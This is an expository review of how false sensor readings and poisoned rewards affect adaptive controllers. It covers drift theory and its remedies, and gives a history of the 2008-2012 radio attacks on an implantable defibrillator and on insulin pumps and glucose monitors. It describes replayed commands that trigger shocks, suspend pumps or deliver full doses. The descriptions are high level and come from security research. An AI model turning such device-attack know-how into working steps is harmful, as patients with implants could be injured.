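# Sensor spoofing and reward manipulation attacks on adaptive closed-loop systems

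## How a closed loop works and where false data can enter

A closed-loop system measures a quantity, acts to change it, and uses the next measurement to choose the next action. Household thermostats work this way, as do aircraft autopilots, pacemakers, and insulin pumps controlled by glucose sensor readings. Anyone who can falsify the readings can influence the system's actions. Sensor spoofing means making a system receive readings that do not match the real quantity. Falsifying a reading after the sensor has produced it, either in transit or in storage, is usually called false data injection. Reward manipulation, also called reward poisoning, means altering the score that a learning program receives for its actions.

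Control engineers, medical-device security researchers and machine-learning theorists have each studied part of this subject, mostly in their own terms. Adaptive systems, which change their own settings based on what they measure, present a problem common to all three fields. False data can cause any closed loop to take a wrong action, but in an adaptive system it can also change the rule that selects all later actions.

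### The parts of a loop

In a closed loop, a sensor measures a quantity in a body or process and sends the reading over a link to a controller. The controller then directs an actuator, which acts on the same body or process.

A pacemaker regulates the timing of the heartbeat. *How Pacemakers Work*, a guide from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, lists three main parts: a generator that creates electrical pulses, wires called leads, and electrodes that sense the natural beat. The electrodes are both sensor and actuator, because they also deliver the pulses. The leads are the link between the electrodes and the controller, a small computer in the generator. Most pacemakers work on demand. According to the American Heart Association, the sensing device turns pacing off while the heart beats above a certain rate and turns it on again when the heartbeat falls below that rate.

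An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) paces the heart and can also shock it back into rhythm. Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, describe their own company's detection logic. The device amplifies and filters the heart's electrical signal, measures the interval between successive beats of the right ventricle, and labels each interval fast or slow by comparing it with a programmed rate threshold. It keeps the ten most recent labels. If eight of the ten are fast, the device opens an episode and starts a timer. If fewer than six are fast, the timer returns to zero. If the timer runs out while the latest interval is still fast, the ICD begins rapid pacing or charges for a shock, unless further checks on the rhythm prevent the therapy.

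Automated insulin delivery (AID) controls glucose in people with diabetes, mostly type 1. Its sensor, a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) worn on the body, reports glucose every few minutes. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) explains that an enzyme sensor under the skin produces a current proportional to the local glucose concentration, and a calibration step converts this current into an estimate of blood glucose. The estimate lags behind actual blood glucose when glucose changes quickly. In the system illustrated in *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* (Bally, Thabit and Hovorka, 2017), the sensor, controller and pump communicate wirelessly, so sensor readings travel by radio, whereas the pacemaker's travel through a wire.

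According to Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, current AID controllers commonly adjust delivery every five minutes. They predict glucose, most often 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and steer it toward a target between 87 and 180 mg/dL, depending on the system. Clinicians call these loops "hybrid" because the user still has to announce meals and, in almost every system, enter the carbohydrate content. If the CGM reads far too high, the controller gives too much insulin and risks dangerously low glucose. A reading that is too low risks too little insulin and high glucose.

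### State and settings

A controller can hold two kinds of memory, its momentary state and its settings. The state records what has just happened, such as the ten interval labels in an ICD. In an AID system, it includes insulin on board, an estimate of the insulin from earlier doses still working in the body. The settings are the numbers that turn readings and state into actions, such as a rate threshold, a glucose target, or a ratio of insulin to carbohydrate.

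Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, use a standard form of controller that keeps the two apart. With the matrices relabeled for simplicity, it has two lines:

zₖ₊₁ = A zₖ + B yₖ

uₖ = K zₖ + D yₖ

Here k counts the measurements, y is the reading that reaches the controller, u is the command that leaves it, and z is the state. The matrices A, B, K and D are the settings. Every reading changes z but not the matrices.

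A false reading therefore enters the state and can affect several later commands before it fades. In the ICD's detection window, a false interval drops out after exactly ten beats. The effects of a false reading may last longer, because correcting the record later cannot undo a shock or a dose of insulin.

### Fixed and adaptive controllers

A fixed controller keeps its rule and settings the same between deliberate updates, for example when a clinician reprograms an implant at a check-up. An adaptive controller revises its own settings from the data it receives while running. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the engineering idea to a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender: an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. A year later Whitaker and colleagues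 gave a concrete procedure, which became known as the MIT rule:

dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is a setting, e is the measured output minus the output the designer wants, and k is a positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the output is too high, so e is positive, and raising θ would raise the output further. The right-hand side is then negative and the rule lowers θ, faster when the gap is larger. Because e comes from the sensor, sensor data now affect the settings as well as the commands, and a false reading can still affect a setting after the reading has ended.

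*Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes an adaptive system as two loops, one above the other. The lower loop is ordinary feedback. The upper loop measures how well the lower one performs and changes its parameters. In practice, engineers often add a third level, which checks whether conditions allow the upper loop to operate correctly. Some designs adjust the controller's settings directly from the observed performance gap, while others first estimate a model of the process and then recompute the settings from it. Either way, adaptation changes only the parameters and leaves the structure of the model and controller as designed (*From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control*, 2025).

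Some systems fall between fixed and adaptive. Many autopilots look up their settings in a stored table according to speed and altitude, a method called gain scheduling. Landau and colleagues do not count this as fully adaptive, because nothing measures whether the new settings improved performance. Gain scheduling also responds to false data differently from a fully adaptive system, because the table never changes and the setting becomes correct again once the speed reading does.

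Medical devices often mix the two types. An ICD's rate threshold stays where the clinician set it. *Rate-Responsive Cardiac Pacing* (Świerżyńska, Oręziak et al., 2023) describes pacemakers that can periodically test whether their pulses make the heart contract and then change the strength of the pulse. Some models also use the activity they have recorded to adjust how strongly the pacing rate responds to exercise.

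Adaptation goes further in automated insulin delivery (AID). The Omnipod 5 is a tubeless pump, or "pod", that the wearer replaces every few days. It starts from a background insulin rate that the user enters. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports that the system then adapts at each pod change, generally settles after two or three changes, and no longer depends on the rate the user chose. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* (Marks, Chu and colleagues, 2025) gives the calculation as half of a weighted average of total daily insulin over the last four or five pods. A glucose reading therefore affects this rate indirectly, through the doses that follow from it. The German and Austrian guideline *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports* puts the period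 with the strongest influence at 12 to 15 days.

| Stored value | Kind of memory | What changes it | How long old data count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD detection window | State | Every heartbeat | Ten beats |
| Insulin on board, Omnipod 5 | State | Every dose | 2 to 6 hours, by user setting |
| ICD rate threshold | Fixed setting | A clinician's reprogramming | Incoming beats never alter it |
| Background rate, Omnipod 5 | Adaptive setting | Each pod change | Mainly the last 12 to 15 days |
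| Meal doses, iLet pump | Adaptive setting | Experience with announced meals | Until further adaptation or a factory reset |

Landau and colleagues reserve the word "adaptive" for systems that steer a measured performance toward a goal, so a system that computes a rate from past doses may not qualify. The broader definition is more useful for studying attacks because the danger depends on whether incoming data can change the settings.

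### Loops that measure a reward

An online learner is a program that updates its choices after each piece of feedback, with no separate training phase. It is also a closed loop, but its measurement is a reward, a number that scores the action it just took. A news site's program might choose a headline, count a click as 1 and no click as 0, and favor the headlines that score well. In the simplest version, called a bandit, the learner chooses one option each round and sees only that option's reward.

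Reinforcement learning, the wider study of learning from rewards, is closely related to control. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues whose title describes reinforcement learning as "direct adaptive optimal control". Both fields face the same dilemma. A learner has to try uncertain options to find out their value, but it also has to use the best known option to benefit from what it has learned. Machine-learning researchers call these exploration and exploitation. In 1960, the control theorist Feldbaum described the same tension as one between probing and caution.

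A glucose controller has a target chosen by a person or a manufacturer, and its readings show only how far the glucose level is from that target. An online learner's reward both measures its performance and defines success. This difference matters for security because if someone inflates the score of a poor option, a learner working exactly as designed will come to prefer that option.

### Where falsehood can enter

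A system's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can influence it. In a closed loop, the earliest is the physical signal, before it reaches the sensor. Signals can mislead sensors even without an attacker. Świerżyńska and colleagues note that a pacemaker which uses an accelerometer to detect exercise can react to a swing, a bumpy road or a horse ride. Pacemakers that estimate breathing from electrical impedance have set the wrong rate in patients connected to mechanical ventilators or heart monitors. Blauw and colleagues report that pressure on a CGM, mostly at night, can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes. In all these cases the electronics work correctly but the reading is wrong, and encrypting the data afterward would not correct it.

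An adversary may also alter a reading as it travels from the sensor to the controller. Teixeira and colleagues model the received reading as y + b, where y is the true reading and b is the term added on whichever channels the adversary can reach. They model commands sent to the actuator the same way. Missing data is a lesser problem than plausible false data because a controller can detect it, although an operator may blame a poor connection. Blauw and colleagues recommend that an automated insulin delivery (AID) system return to the patient's preset insulin rates after losing glucose values for more than 10 to 20 minutes. False values that keep arriving regularly would not trigger that rule.

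Stored data are another entry point that is easy to overlook. A CGM that needs calibration stores a conversion factor, so an inaccurate finger-prick measurement can make a good sensor less accurate until the next calibration. A pump's dose history can also become misleading. Marks and colleagues discuss patients who switch to insulin of double concentration, which delivers the same dose in half the volume. The pump still counts doses as though the insulin were ordinary strength, so its history, though accurate when recorded, now implies doses twice as large as the patient needs. They advise a factory reset before the switch for the iLet, the Omnipod 5 and Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, though the 780G allows only one reset in the life of the pump. This case involves no attacker, but it shows that recovery from bad stored data depends on whether the designers provided a way to erase it.

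An attacker who can produce or edit the feedback can also introduce false data through the reward. This may require no technical intrusion. When the reward is calculated from clicks or ratings, users supply the sensor data and can falsify it by clicking or rating dishonestly.

The command channel bypasses sensing. Clinicians adjust pacemakers and ICDs with an external programmer, and users operate insulin pumps from a handheld controller or a phone. An impostor on this channel could change a setting or start a therapy while every sensor reading remained accurate. Many well-known disclosures about medical devices, beginning with the first public attacks on a defibrillator in 2008, concern this channel. These attacks involve neither sensor spoofing nor reward manipulation, and they provide little evidence about how a controller handles false measurements. A device can refuse commands from a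 sender who fails an identity check, but confirming a sensor's identity does not show whether the signal it measured was genuine.

### Describing an adversary

We can describe any adversary by what it can observe, what it can alter, and how much it can alter. Teixeira and colleagues instead classify adversaries by their prior knowledge of the system, their ability to read its data during the attack, and their ability to disrupt it. The first two concern what an adversary can observe. In this scheme, an eavesdropper can read data but cannot disrupt the process, while someone who blocks messages at random needs neither prior knowledge nor access to the messages' contents. Their example of a well-equipped adversary is Stuxnet, malware that could record and manipulate data in an industrial control network and whose complexity suggested that its developers knew the target in some detail.

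The scheme specifies which channels an adversary can change but does not directly cap the size of the change. The adversary is limited mainly by wanting to avoid setting off an alarm. Research on online learners usually sets an explicit cap, called the corruption budget C, on the total amount by which the adversary may alter the rewards. Any guarantee requires some limit of this kind, because an adversary who could replace every reading with any values it chose could supply the record of a healthy system, and no method that relied on the record alone could detect the attack.

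Accidents fit the same description. Someone who lies on a glucose sensor while asleep alters one reading in one direction, for half an hour at most, and does so without observing the loop. Engineers can test a device against such errors by recording how often they occur. Those statistics help much less against an adversary who can watch the loop and choose when to act.

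## Before 2008: adaptive controllers and bad signals

Decades before anyone studied deliberate attacks on adaptive controllers, control engineers learned that bad data can ruin them. They call the problem parameter drift, in which bad data gradually moves a controller's settings away from useful values. In lecture slides on the history of adaptive control, Bernhardsson and Åström describe a "brave period" between 1950 and 1970, when engineers devised adaptive schemes for aircraft and flew them without analyzing them first. Some of the flight tests ended in disaster.

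According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the MIT rule could become unstable when the adjustment lagged too far behind the measured error, and researchers replaced it with laws whose stability they could prove. By 1980 several groups had proved that the output error would shrink to zero while every signal in the loop stayed within limits. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew the general structure of the process and that nothing outside the loop disturbed it.

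### How a small error moves a setting without limit

Many of the laws from this period keep the form of the MIT rule but replace its last factor with φ, the signal that the setting multiplies:

dθ/dt = −k · e · φ

The setting θ still moves in proportion to the output error e and stands still when the error is zero.

*Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) uses a very simple case. The controller should hold an output y at zero, and the setting is a feedback gain, which determines how hard the controller pushes y back. The error and the multiplied signal are then both y. With the sign arranged so that a larger gain pushes harder, the law becomes

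dθ/dt = Γ y²

where Γ is a positive constant. After a single knock y dies away and the gain levels off. But a square is never negative, so this law can raise the gain and can never lower it. If a disturbance persists, y does not stay at zero and the gain keeps rising. A higher gain makes the remaining y smaller, which slows the rise, but no finite gain removes y altogether.

Sensor errors that average zero can have the same effect. Suppose y is zero and a sensor reads alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. The readings average zero, but their squares average 0.01, so the gain climbs. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe drift as a form of windup. The adaptive law is an integrator, which adds up its input over time, and a persistent disturbance keeps the sum growing.

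The same effect breaks the older stability proofs. They track a quantity V that combines the output error with the distance between the setting and its correct value θ*. In one dimension,

V = p e² + (θ − θ*)²

where p is positive. Without a disturbance V changes at the rate −q e², with q also positive, so it can never grow. A disturbance v adds a second term:

dV/dt = −q e² + 2p e v

When the error is large, the first term dominates and V falls. When the error is smaller than 2p|v|/q, the second term can dominate and V can grow. Because the error is small, that growth has to come from the setting. A small error therefore doesn't reliably indicate which way to move the setting.

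### The counterexamples

Egardt studied disturbances in a 1978 doctoral thesis at Lund and in the book *Stability of Adaptive Controllers* (1979), the earliest work that Annaswamy and Fradkov list on making adaptive controllers robust. In two 1980 papers, *Stability Analysis of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Systems* and *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Schemes*, Egardt gave sufficient conditions for a loop to stay stable, meaning that bounded disturbances produce only bounded signals, without assuming in advance that the loop was stable.

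Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how easily the published algorithms could fail outside such conditions. They presented their counterexamples in 1982 in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* and published the final version in 1985 as *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. In their simulations, the designer's model includes the process's slow response but omits a fast, heavily damped one. They argue that every physical system has some such fast behavior and that trying to model all of it is futile.

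The controller computes its command u from the target r and the measured output y, using two adjustable settings, here relabeled f and g:

u = f y + g r

Rohrs and colleagues add the disturbance to the output before it reaches the controller. Mathematically, this is a sensor error in the same form that Teixeira and colleagues later used to describe false data. The table gives the main runs, with times in simulated seconds. At the "critical frequency", the process responds exactly half a cycle late, so a correction reinforces the error it was meant to cancel.

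| Target | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 plus a wave of size 1.85 at the critical frequency | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 plus a wave of size 2.0 at about half that frequency | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
| Constant 2.0 | Wave of size 0.5 at the critical frequency | Unstable within 72 seconds |
| Constant 2.0 | Wave of size 0.5 at about half that frequency | Output appears to settle, f drifts, unstable within 560 seconds |
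| Zero | Constant 3.0 | Output settles with an error, f drifts, unstable within 1,120 seconds |

A designer can avoid the first failure by keeping fast oscillations out of the target signal. The last two are harder to prevent because the designer does not control the disturbance and the output looks acceptable for most of the run.

In the published example, when the target and the output are both 2.0, only the sum of f and g matters, and it must equal 0.5. The designer's model calls for f = −1 and g = 1.5, but f = −10 and g = 10.5 would hold the same steady output. The disturbance pushes the pair along this line of settings. The loop becomes unstable once f falls below about −17, according to a standard stability test on the full process, including its fast response. A fixed controller with f = −1 would have let some of the disturbance through but stayed stable, because disturbances do not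 affect stability in an ordinary linear design.

The speed of the drift follows from the adaptive law. The disturbance appears both in the error, as a wave of size a, and in the signal that the setting multiplies, as a wave of size c. The law multiplies the two and adds up the result, which gives

f = f₀ + ½ a c t cos ψ + terms that stay bounded

where f₀ is the starting value, t is time and ψ is the lag between the two waves. Both a and c are proportional to the disturbance, so the drift is proportional to its square. Halving the disturbance makes the time to instability four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues stress that no disturbance is small enough to be harmless if it lasts, and that filtering the output only delays the failure.

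They found the same weakness across the main families of adaptive algorithms. Rohrs's 1982 doctoral thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, covers both continuous-time and discrete-time designs.

### How the field replied

In a 1983 report of the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. They also thanked two colleagues for finding errors in their earlier simulations, which they had corrected. By 1985 they had softened their conclusion and accepted adaptive control where engineers could guarantee stability another way, for example by switching to a known stable backup controller. They had also added a discussion of whether a more varied target signal could prevent the drift.

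Karl Johan Åström argued for this second explanation in a commentary that the journal printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. Åström wrote that a constant target contains enough information to determine one setting. A controller that adjusts two settings can end up anywhere along a curve, and disturbances move it along that curve. On this view, the algorithms failed because they kept learning from data that contained too little information to determine both settings. Åström still thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" and credited the debate with inspiring much of the later work on robustness.

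Other replies were more mathematical. In *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (1985), Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly proved a stability criterion for loops whose settings change slowly. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues wrote in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that most of the early answers to the counterexample were qualitative or held only near a particular operating condition, and that many depended on properties of the target signal.

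### Four remedies

A small error is poor evidence that the settings are wrong, so an adaptive law can use a dead zone, changing the settings only when the error exceeds a threshold. Narendra and Peterson (1981), in *Bounded Error Adaptive Control Part II*, proved that this works if the threshold is large enough for the known size of the disturbance. The proof is short when the controller can measure the whole state of the process. Outside the dead zone, the Lyapunov function V falls at no less than a fixed rate, and it cannot fall below zero, so the loop can spend only a limited total time adapting.

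In one of Narendra and Peterson's simulations, with no dead zone and a target of zero, the output error tended to zero while the error in the settings grew without bound, which would have misled anyone watching the output. With a dead zone, the settings reached constant values in finite time. However, the dead zone leaves a lasting output error, which can remain even after the disturbance disappears. This error was larger when they widened the zone from 2 to 5. The designer also has to know a bound on the disturbance. Narendra and Peterson found that thresholds calculated from theory were generally too cautious, and the smaller of their two zones was less than half the calculated value of 4.87. Engineers are still refining rules for when to stop adapting, as in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026).

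A permitted range limits the controller's settings without changing how it handles small errors. In *Stable Model Reference Adaptive Control in the Presence of Bounded Disturbances*, Kreisselmeier and Narendra (1981) left the adaptive law unchanged until the settings exceeded a known limit, beyond which an extra term pulled them back. This bounds the settings directly, but the other signals could still grow. The paper proves by contradiction that they stay bounded. If the signals were very large for a long time, a bounded disturbance would be tiny by comparison, and the loop would behave almost as it does without one. The signals would then shrink, contradicting the assumption that they keep growing.

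Projection is a stricter version. When an update would push a setting past the edge of its range, the algorithm discards the part of the update that points outward. Hussain and colleagues showed that projection keeps all signals bounded for any target signal, in a class of processes that includes Rohrs's example. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, used projection for larger systems whose full state the controller can measure, with flight control in mind.

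With a permitted range, unlike a dead zone, the error can still reach zero once the disturbance stops. But the designer must know a range that contains the right setting, and the setting can still drift within it. A wide range gives little protection against moderate errors, while a narrow one prevents the controller from following a real change in the process.

Leakage needs no such range. It adds a constant pull toward zero, usually under the name sigma-modification:

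dθ/dt = Γ y² − σ θ

where σ is a small positive number. If y² never exceeds some value M, a gain that starts below ΓM/σ cannot rise past it, because at that point the pull cancels the push. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) shows the need for it in a simulation with four settings. Without leakage the controller regulated the output very well, but under a persistent disturbance its settings grew without bound.

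Leakage also lowers a gain that is already correct. When y is near zero, leakage is the only term left in the adaptation law, so the gain declines. If the process needs that gain to stay stable, y has to grow again before the law can raise it. A smaller σ lowers the gain more slowly but allows it to drift further.

The fourth remedy changes the data by making the signal persistently exciting, which means that over every time window of some fixed length, it varies enough to reveal the effect of each setting separately. For the two settings f and g, a slow wave in the target can do this, but a constant target cannot. Annaswamy and Fradkov show that in one common design, the settings stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. In Narendra and Peterson's simulations, a sufficiently varied target kept everything bounded without a dead zone.

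Excitation means deliberately disturbing the process, strongly enough to outweigh the unwanted disturbance. It must also be slow, because fast waves caused instability in Rohrs's first run. Rohrs and colleagues warned that even with excitation, a loop may tolerate only extremely small disturbances. For systems that cannot supply suitable signals, Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and switching adaptation off when it is too low, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

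Without enough excitation, failure can come in bursts. Annaswamy and Fradkov illustrate this with a loop in which each output is g times the previous one plus a constant, where g now depends on the drifting settings. The loop is stable while g lies between −1 and 1. If drift moves g to −1, the output starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing excitation, so the settings readjust and the output settles. Drift can then begin again.

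### A heater that learns

The trade-offs are easier to compare in a household example. A heater estimates how much heat a room loses and stores the result as a setting. Each update moves the setting one tenth of the way to the latest estimate. The setting starts out correct, and then a sensor fault makes ten estimates 10% too high. After n faulty updates the setting is too high by

10% × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

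which comes to 6.5% after ten. Once the fault ends, each good update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after ten good updates the setting is still about 2.3% off. A fixed setting would never have moved.

The table adds three of the remedies. The permitted range is 2% either side of the original setting. With the dead zone, the controller ignores any estimate within 3 percentage points of the current setting. With leakage, each update also moves the setting one tenth of the way back toward its original value. The last column shows the results when the sensor works but the room's heat loss permanently rises by 10%, perhaps because someone removed insulation. All figures are percentages of the original correct value.

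| Rule | Error after ten faulty updates | Error after ten good updates | Lasting error after a real 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted learning | 6.5% | 2.3% | None |
| Fixed setting | None | None | 10% |
| Permitted range | 2% | 0.7% | 8% |
| Dead zone | 6.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Leakage | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

The permitted range limits the damage to 2%, which the setting reaches on the third faulty update, but it also blocks most of a genuine change. The dead zone does not help during the fault, because the false estimates are too far from the setting to be filtered out, and it then stops the recovery early. A dead zone wider than 10% would have filtered out the fault, along with any real change of the same size. Excitation would mean varying the room temperature to improve the estimates, which would make the room somewhat less comfortable and would not correct a sensor that reads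 wrongly throughout.

Fixed controllers can accumulate errors as well. Many have an integral term, which adds up the temperature error over time and supplies more heat the longer the room seems too cold. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the sum grows until the room is two degrees too warm. When the thermometer reads correctly again, the error changes sign and the sum shrinks until the room is back at its target. Feedback corrects the sum because the sum directly affects the temperature that the controller measures. In Rohrs's simulations, however, the adaptive controller's settings could move a long way without changing the average output, so ordinary feedback did not correct them.

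All of this work treated disturbances as part of the environment. For Rohrs and colleagues, the typical unknown disturbance was the 60-hertz hum of the electricity supply. The proofs of Narendra, Peterson and Kreisselmeier require only that a disturbance stay below some limit, so in principle they also cover one that a person chose within that limit. But they guarantee only that signals stay bounded, which is weaker than keeping the settings accurate. Designers would also have to base the limit on the disturbances they expected, and an adversary could exceed it. Much of the theory of parameter estimation assumed even less troublesome data. The standard case in the textbook by Landau and colleagues is a random disturbance with an average of zero. Deliberate poisoning of controllers that learn became a research subject only much later.

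## 2008 to 2012: the first public attacks on defibrillators and insulin pumps

The first public attacks on medical closed loops involved fixed controllers, and most did not target the sensors. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers showed that an unauthorized person could send radio commands to a defibrillator and to insulin pumps. They achieved much less with false sensor readings. Few pumps of the time would have acted on a false reading automatically, because the wearer was usually the controller. Dark Reading's *Getting Root On The Human Body* (2011) explained that a glucose sensor sent its readings to a small display, and the wearer then operated the pump by hand.

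### A defibrillator on the bench

*Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) examined one implantable defibrillator model, the Medtronic Maximo DR, which reached the US market in 2003. The team included computer scientists and a cardiologist who had chaired a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory panel on heart devices. They knew of no earlier rigorous public study of a real implant's security. They ran all their tests on a bench, without a patient, and used invented patient records. Their attacks worked from several centimeters away, and they did not try to extend that range.

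The researchers considered three kinds of attacker. The first has a commercial programmer of the kind clinicians use, and the researchers found nothing in the programmers they tested that restricted their use to authorized staff. The second only listens to the radio traffic. The third transmits with a software radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer program. The table summarizes their results.

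| What the adversary achieved | Commercial programmer | Eavesdropper | Software radio transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the ICD and identified its model and serial number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obtained the patient's name, history and live heart data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed device settings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changed or disabled therapies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Commanded a shock | Yes | No | Yes |

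The ICD and its programmer exchanged data without encryption, which exposed the patient's name, date of birth and medical history, along with the doctor's name and phone number.

The researchers changed settings with a replay attack, in which they recorded a genuine programmer's transmissions and played them back. They used each recording only against the ICD it was made with, and they did not build a transmitter that could do everything a programmer can. In one test they turned off all the therapies they had previously enabled, which leaves an ICD unable to respond to a dangerous heart rhythm.

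The commanded shock came from a test function. When doctors implant an ICD, they often use a weak, precisely timed shock to start ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm, and check that the device stops it. With a resistor in place of a heart, at least three of 30 replays produced this shock. The pulses averaged 137.7 volts, compared with 138.4 volts when the genuine programmer sent the command.

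The ICD delivered the shock even when its automatic therapies were turned off, so it would not have treated the fibrillation that the test is designed to cause. The software on the programmer made this difficult for a doctor to do by accident, but the implant itself had no such check. Halperin and colleagues concluded that an implant should refuse to run the test unless the therapy being tested is on. This check needs no secret key, and it would also protect against a faulty programmer.

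The researchers also found signs that an adversary could keep the ICD transmitting continually, which might drain its battery, but they did not measure how much power this used. They came closest to giving the ICD a false reading when they wired a signal generator to its sensing port in place of a heart. They did this to recognize the heartbeat in the data it transmitted, and did not study which therapies a false heartbeat would trigger.

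The researchers deliberately left out details that would have made the paper a guide to attacking ICDs. Contrary to the usual practice in their field, they also described no scenarios in which an attacker harms a patient. They knew of no patient ever harmed by a malicious attack on an implant.

### Insulin pumps and glucose sensors

In *Hijacking an insulin pump* (June 2011), Li, Raghunathan and Jha reported laboratory attacks on a popular glucose monitoring and insulin delivery system. Using public information and ordinary hardware, they listened to the devices' radio traffic and impersonated the devices to alter the treatment. A poster from the same group, *Enhancing the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical Devices* (Zhang, Li and colleagues), lists commands that stop the pump or deliver a dose. It also lists outdated or invented glucose values that could trigger the wrong treatment. Sending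 an invented value is false data injection. The only range the poster gives is for controlling the pump, which was easy from more than 20 meters away. It does not report how much a false glucose value changed a dose.

Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with type 1 diabetes, experimented on his own equipment and presented the results that August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. He attacked the pump through its command channel. Dark Reading reported that he demonstrated how to turn it off remotely, with only a small chirp to warn the wearer. Radcliffe said he could also change any setting without any warning.

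Radcliffe had less success with the glucose sensor. According to SecurityWeek, he could not decode its signal, but he could record it and play it back, which held his monitor at an unchanging value. Robertson's 2011 Associated Press story, *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking*, reports that this worked on two different monitors. A wearer who trusted the old reading might take the wrong dose. Radcliffe could not choose the false value, although he thought it technically possible. Reverberi and Oswald later forged readings on another marketed monitor, as they describe in *Breaking (and Fixing) a Widely Used Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*.

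Some press coverage confused these findings. Robertson gave a range of a couple of hundred feet for the pump and, "with a powerful enough antenna", half a mile for the glucose monitors. Another outlet gave the half-mile range for the pump. Hanselman (2011), a programmer and pump user, pointed out this error in *Hackers can kill Diabetics with Insulin Pumps from a half mile away* and objected to the alarm it caused. But Hanselman also understated the attack. Radcliffe's summary, written before the talk, included the sentence "I have not accomplished my mission", which Hanselman took to mean that Radcliffe had not hacked a pump. Radcliffe replied that he had suspended the pump and changed its settings on stage, and Hanselman added the exchange to the article.

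Three weeks after the talk, Radcliffe identified Medtronic as the pump's maker. He said the company had ignored his calls and emails, even after the Department of Homeland Security helped introduce him. Robertson (2011) reports in *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk* that Medtronic would not discuss this directly. The company had said that users could protect themselves by turning off the pump's wireless function, but Radcliffe said the function he had exploited could not be turned off. He switched brands but advised Medtronic's customers to keep using their pumps, because the attack was still hard to carry out in practice. Recalls and patches for insulin pumps came years later.

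Radcliffe's attack required the pump's identity number. In October 2011 Barnaby Jack, a researcher at the security company McAfee, showed that he could obtain the number by radio. CSO Online's *Lethal medical device hack taken to next level* (2011) describes how Jack made a pump containing blue food coloring deliver its largest single dose, 25 units, onto a test bench. A man who wore the same model said ten units of insulin would probably put him in the hospital.

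Jack told The Washington Times (2011) that he could keep a pump running until it was empty. The following April, ABC News' *Can Your Insulin Pump Be Hacked?* (2012) reported that he had made one dispense all 300 units in its reservoir. Jack also claimed he could influence "any pump" within 300 feet, which is a broader claim than a demonstration on one model can support.

Jack later moved to the security company IOActive and turned to heart implants. In IOActive's *Broken Hearts* (2013), he wrote that his software could find newer pacemakers and ICDs, rewrite their internal software and, on ICDs, trigger shocks. The post contains no test results, and he withheld the details for safety. He called the threat of a malicious attack on a patient slim.

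The table separates what researchers or eyewitnesses reported on real equipment from claims that came without published evidence.

| Work | Reported on hardware | Asserted only | Where it entered the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halperin and colleagues, ICD | Private data read, therapies disabled, test shock commanded | Faster battery drain | Command channel |
| Li and colleagues, pump system | Traffic read, devices impersonated to alter therapy | Effect of a false glucose value on a dose | Command channel and glucose reading |
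| Radcliffe, pump | Pump suspended and settings changed | Other brands may be vulnerable | Command channel |
| Radcliffe, glucose sensor | Old readings repeated on two monitors | Chosen false values, half-mile range | Glucose reading |
| Jack, pump | Identity number obtained, largest dose delivered | Control of any pump within 300 feet | Command channel |
| Jack, pacemakers and ICDs | Nothing published | Rewritten software, remote shocks | Command channel |

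Only two of the six rows concern a reading, and nobody published a test of a controller acting on the false value in either case. Radcliffe and Kevin Fu, a researcher on the 2008 ICD study, both expected false readings to become more important. Radcliffe pointed to a diabetes charity's project to connect glucose sensors directly to pumps, which would remove the wearer's chance to question a strange reading. Fu made a similar point in the American College of Cardiology's *Hack Attacks* (2012), saying that algorithms would make the dosing decisions once pumps were matched with internal monitors. He thought the problem was coming but that "the sky is not falling yet".

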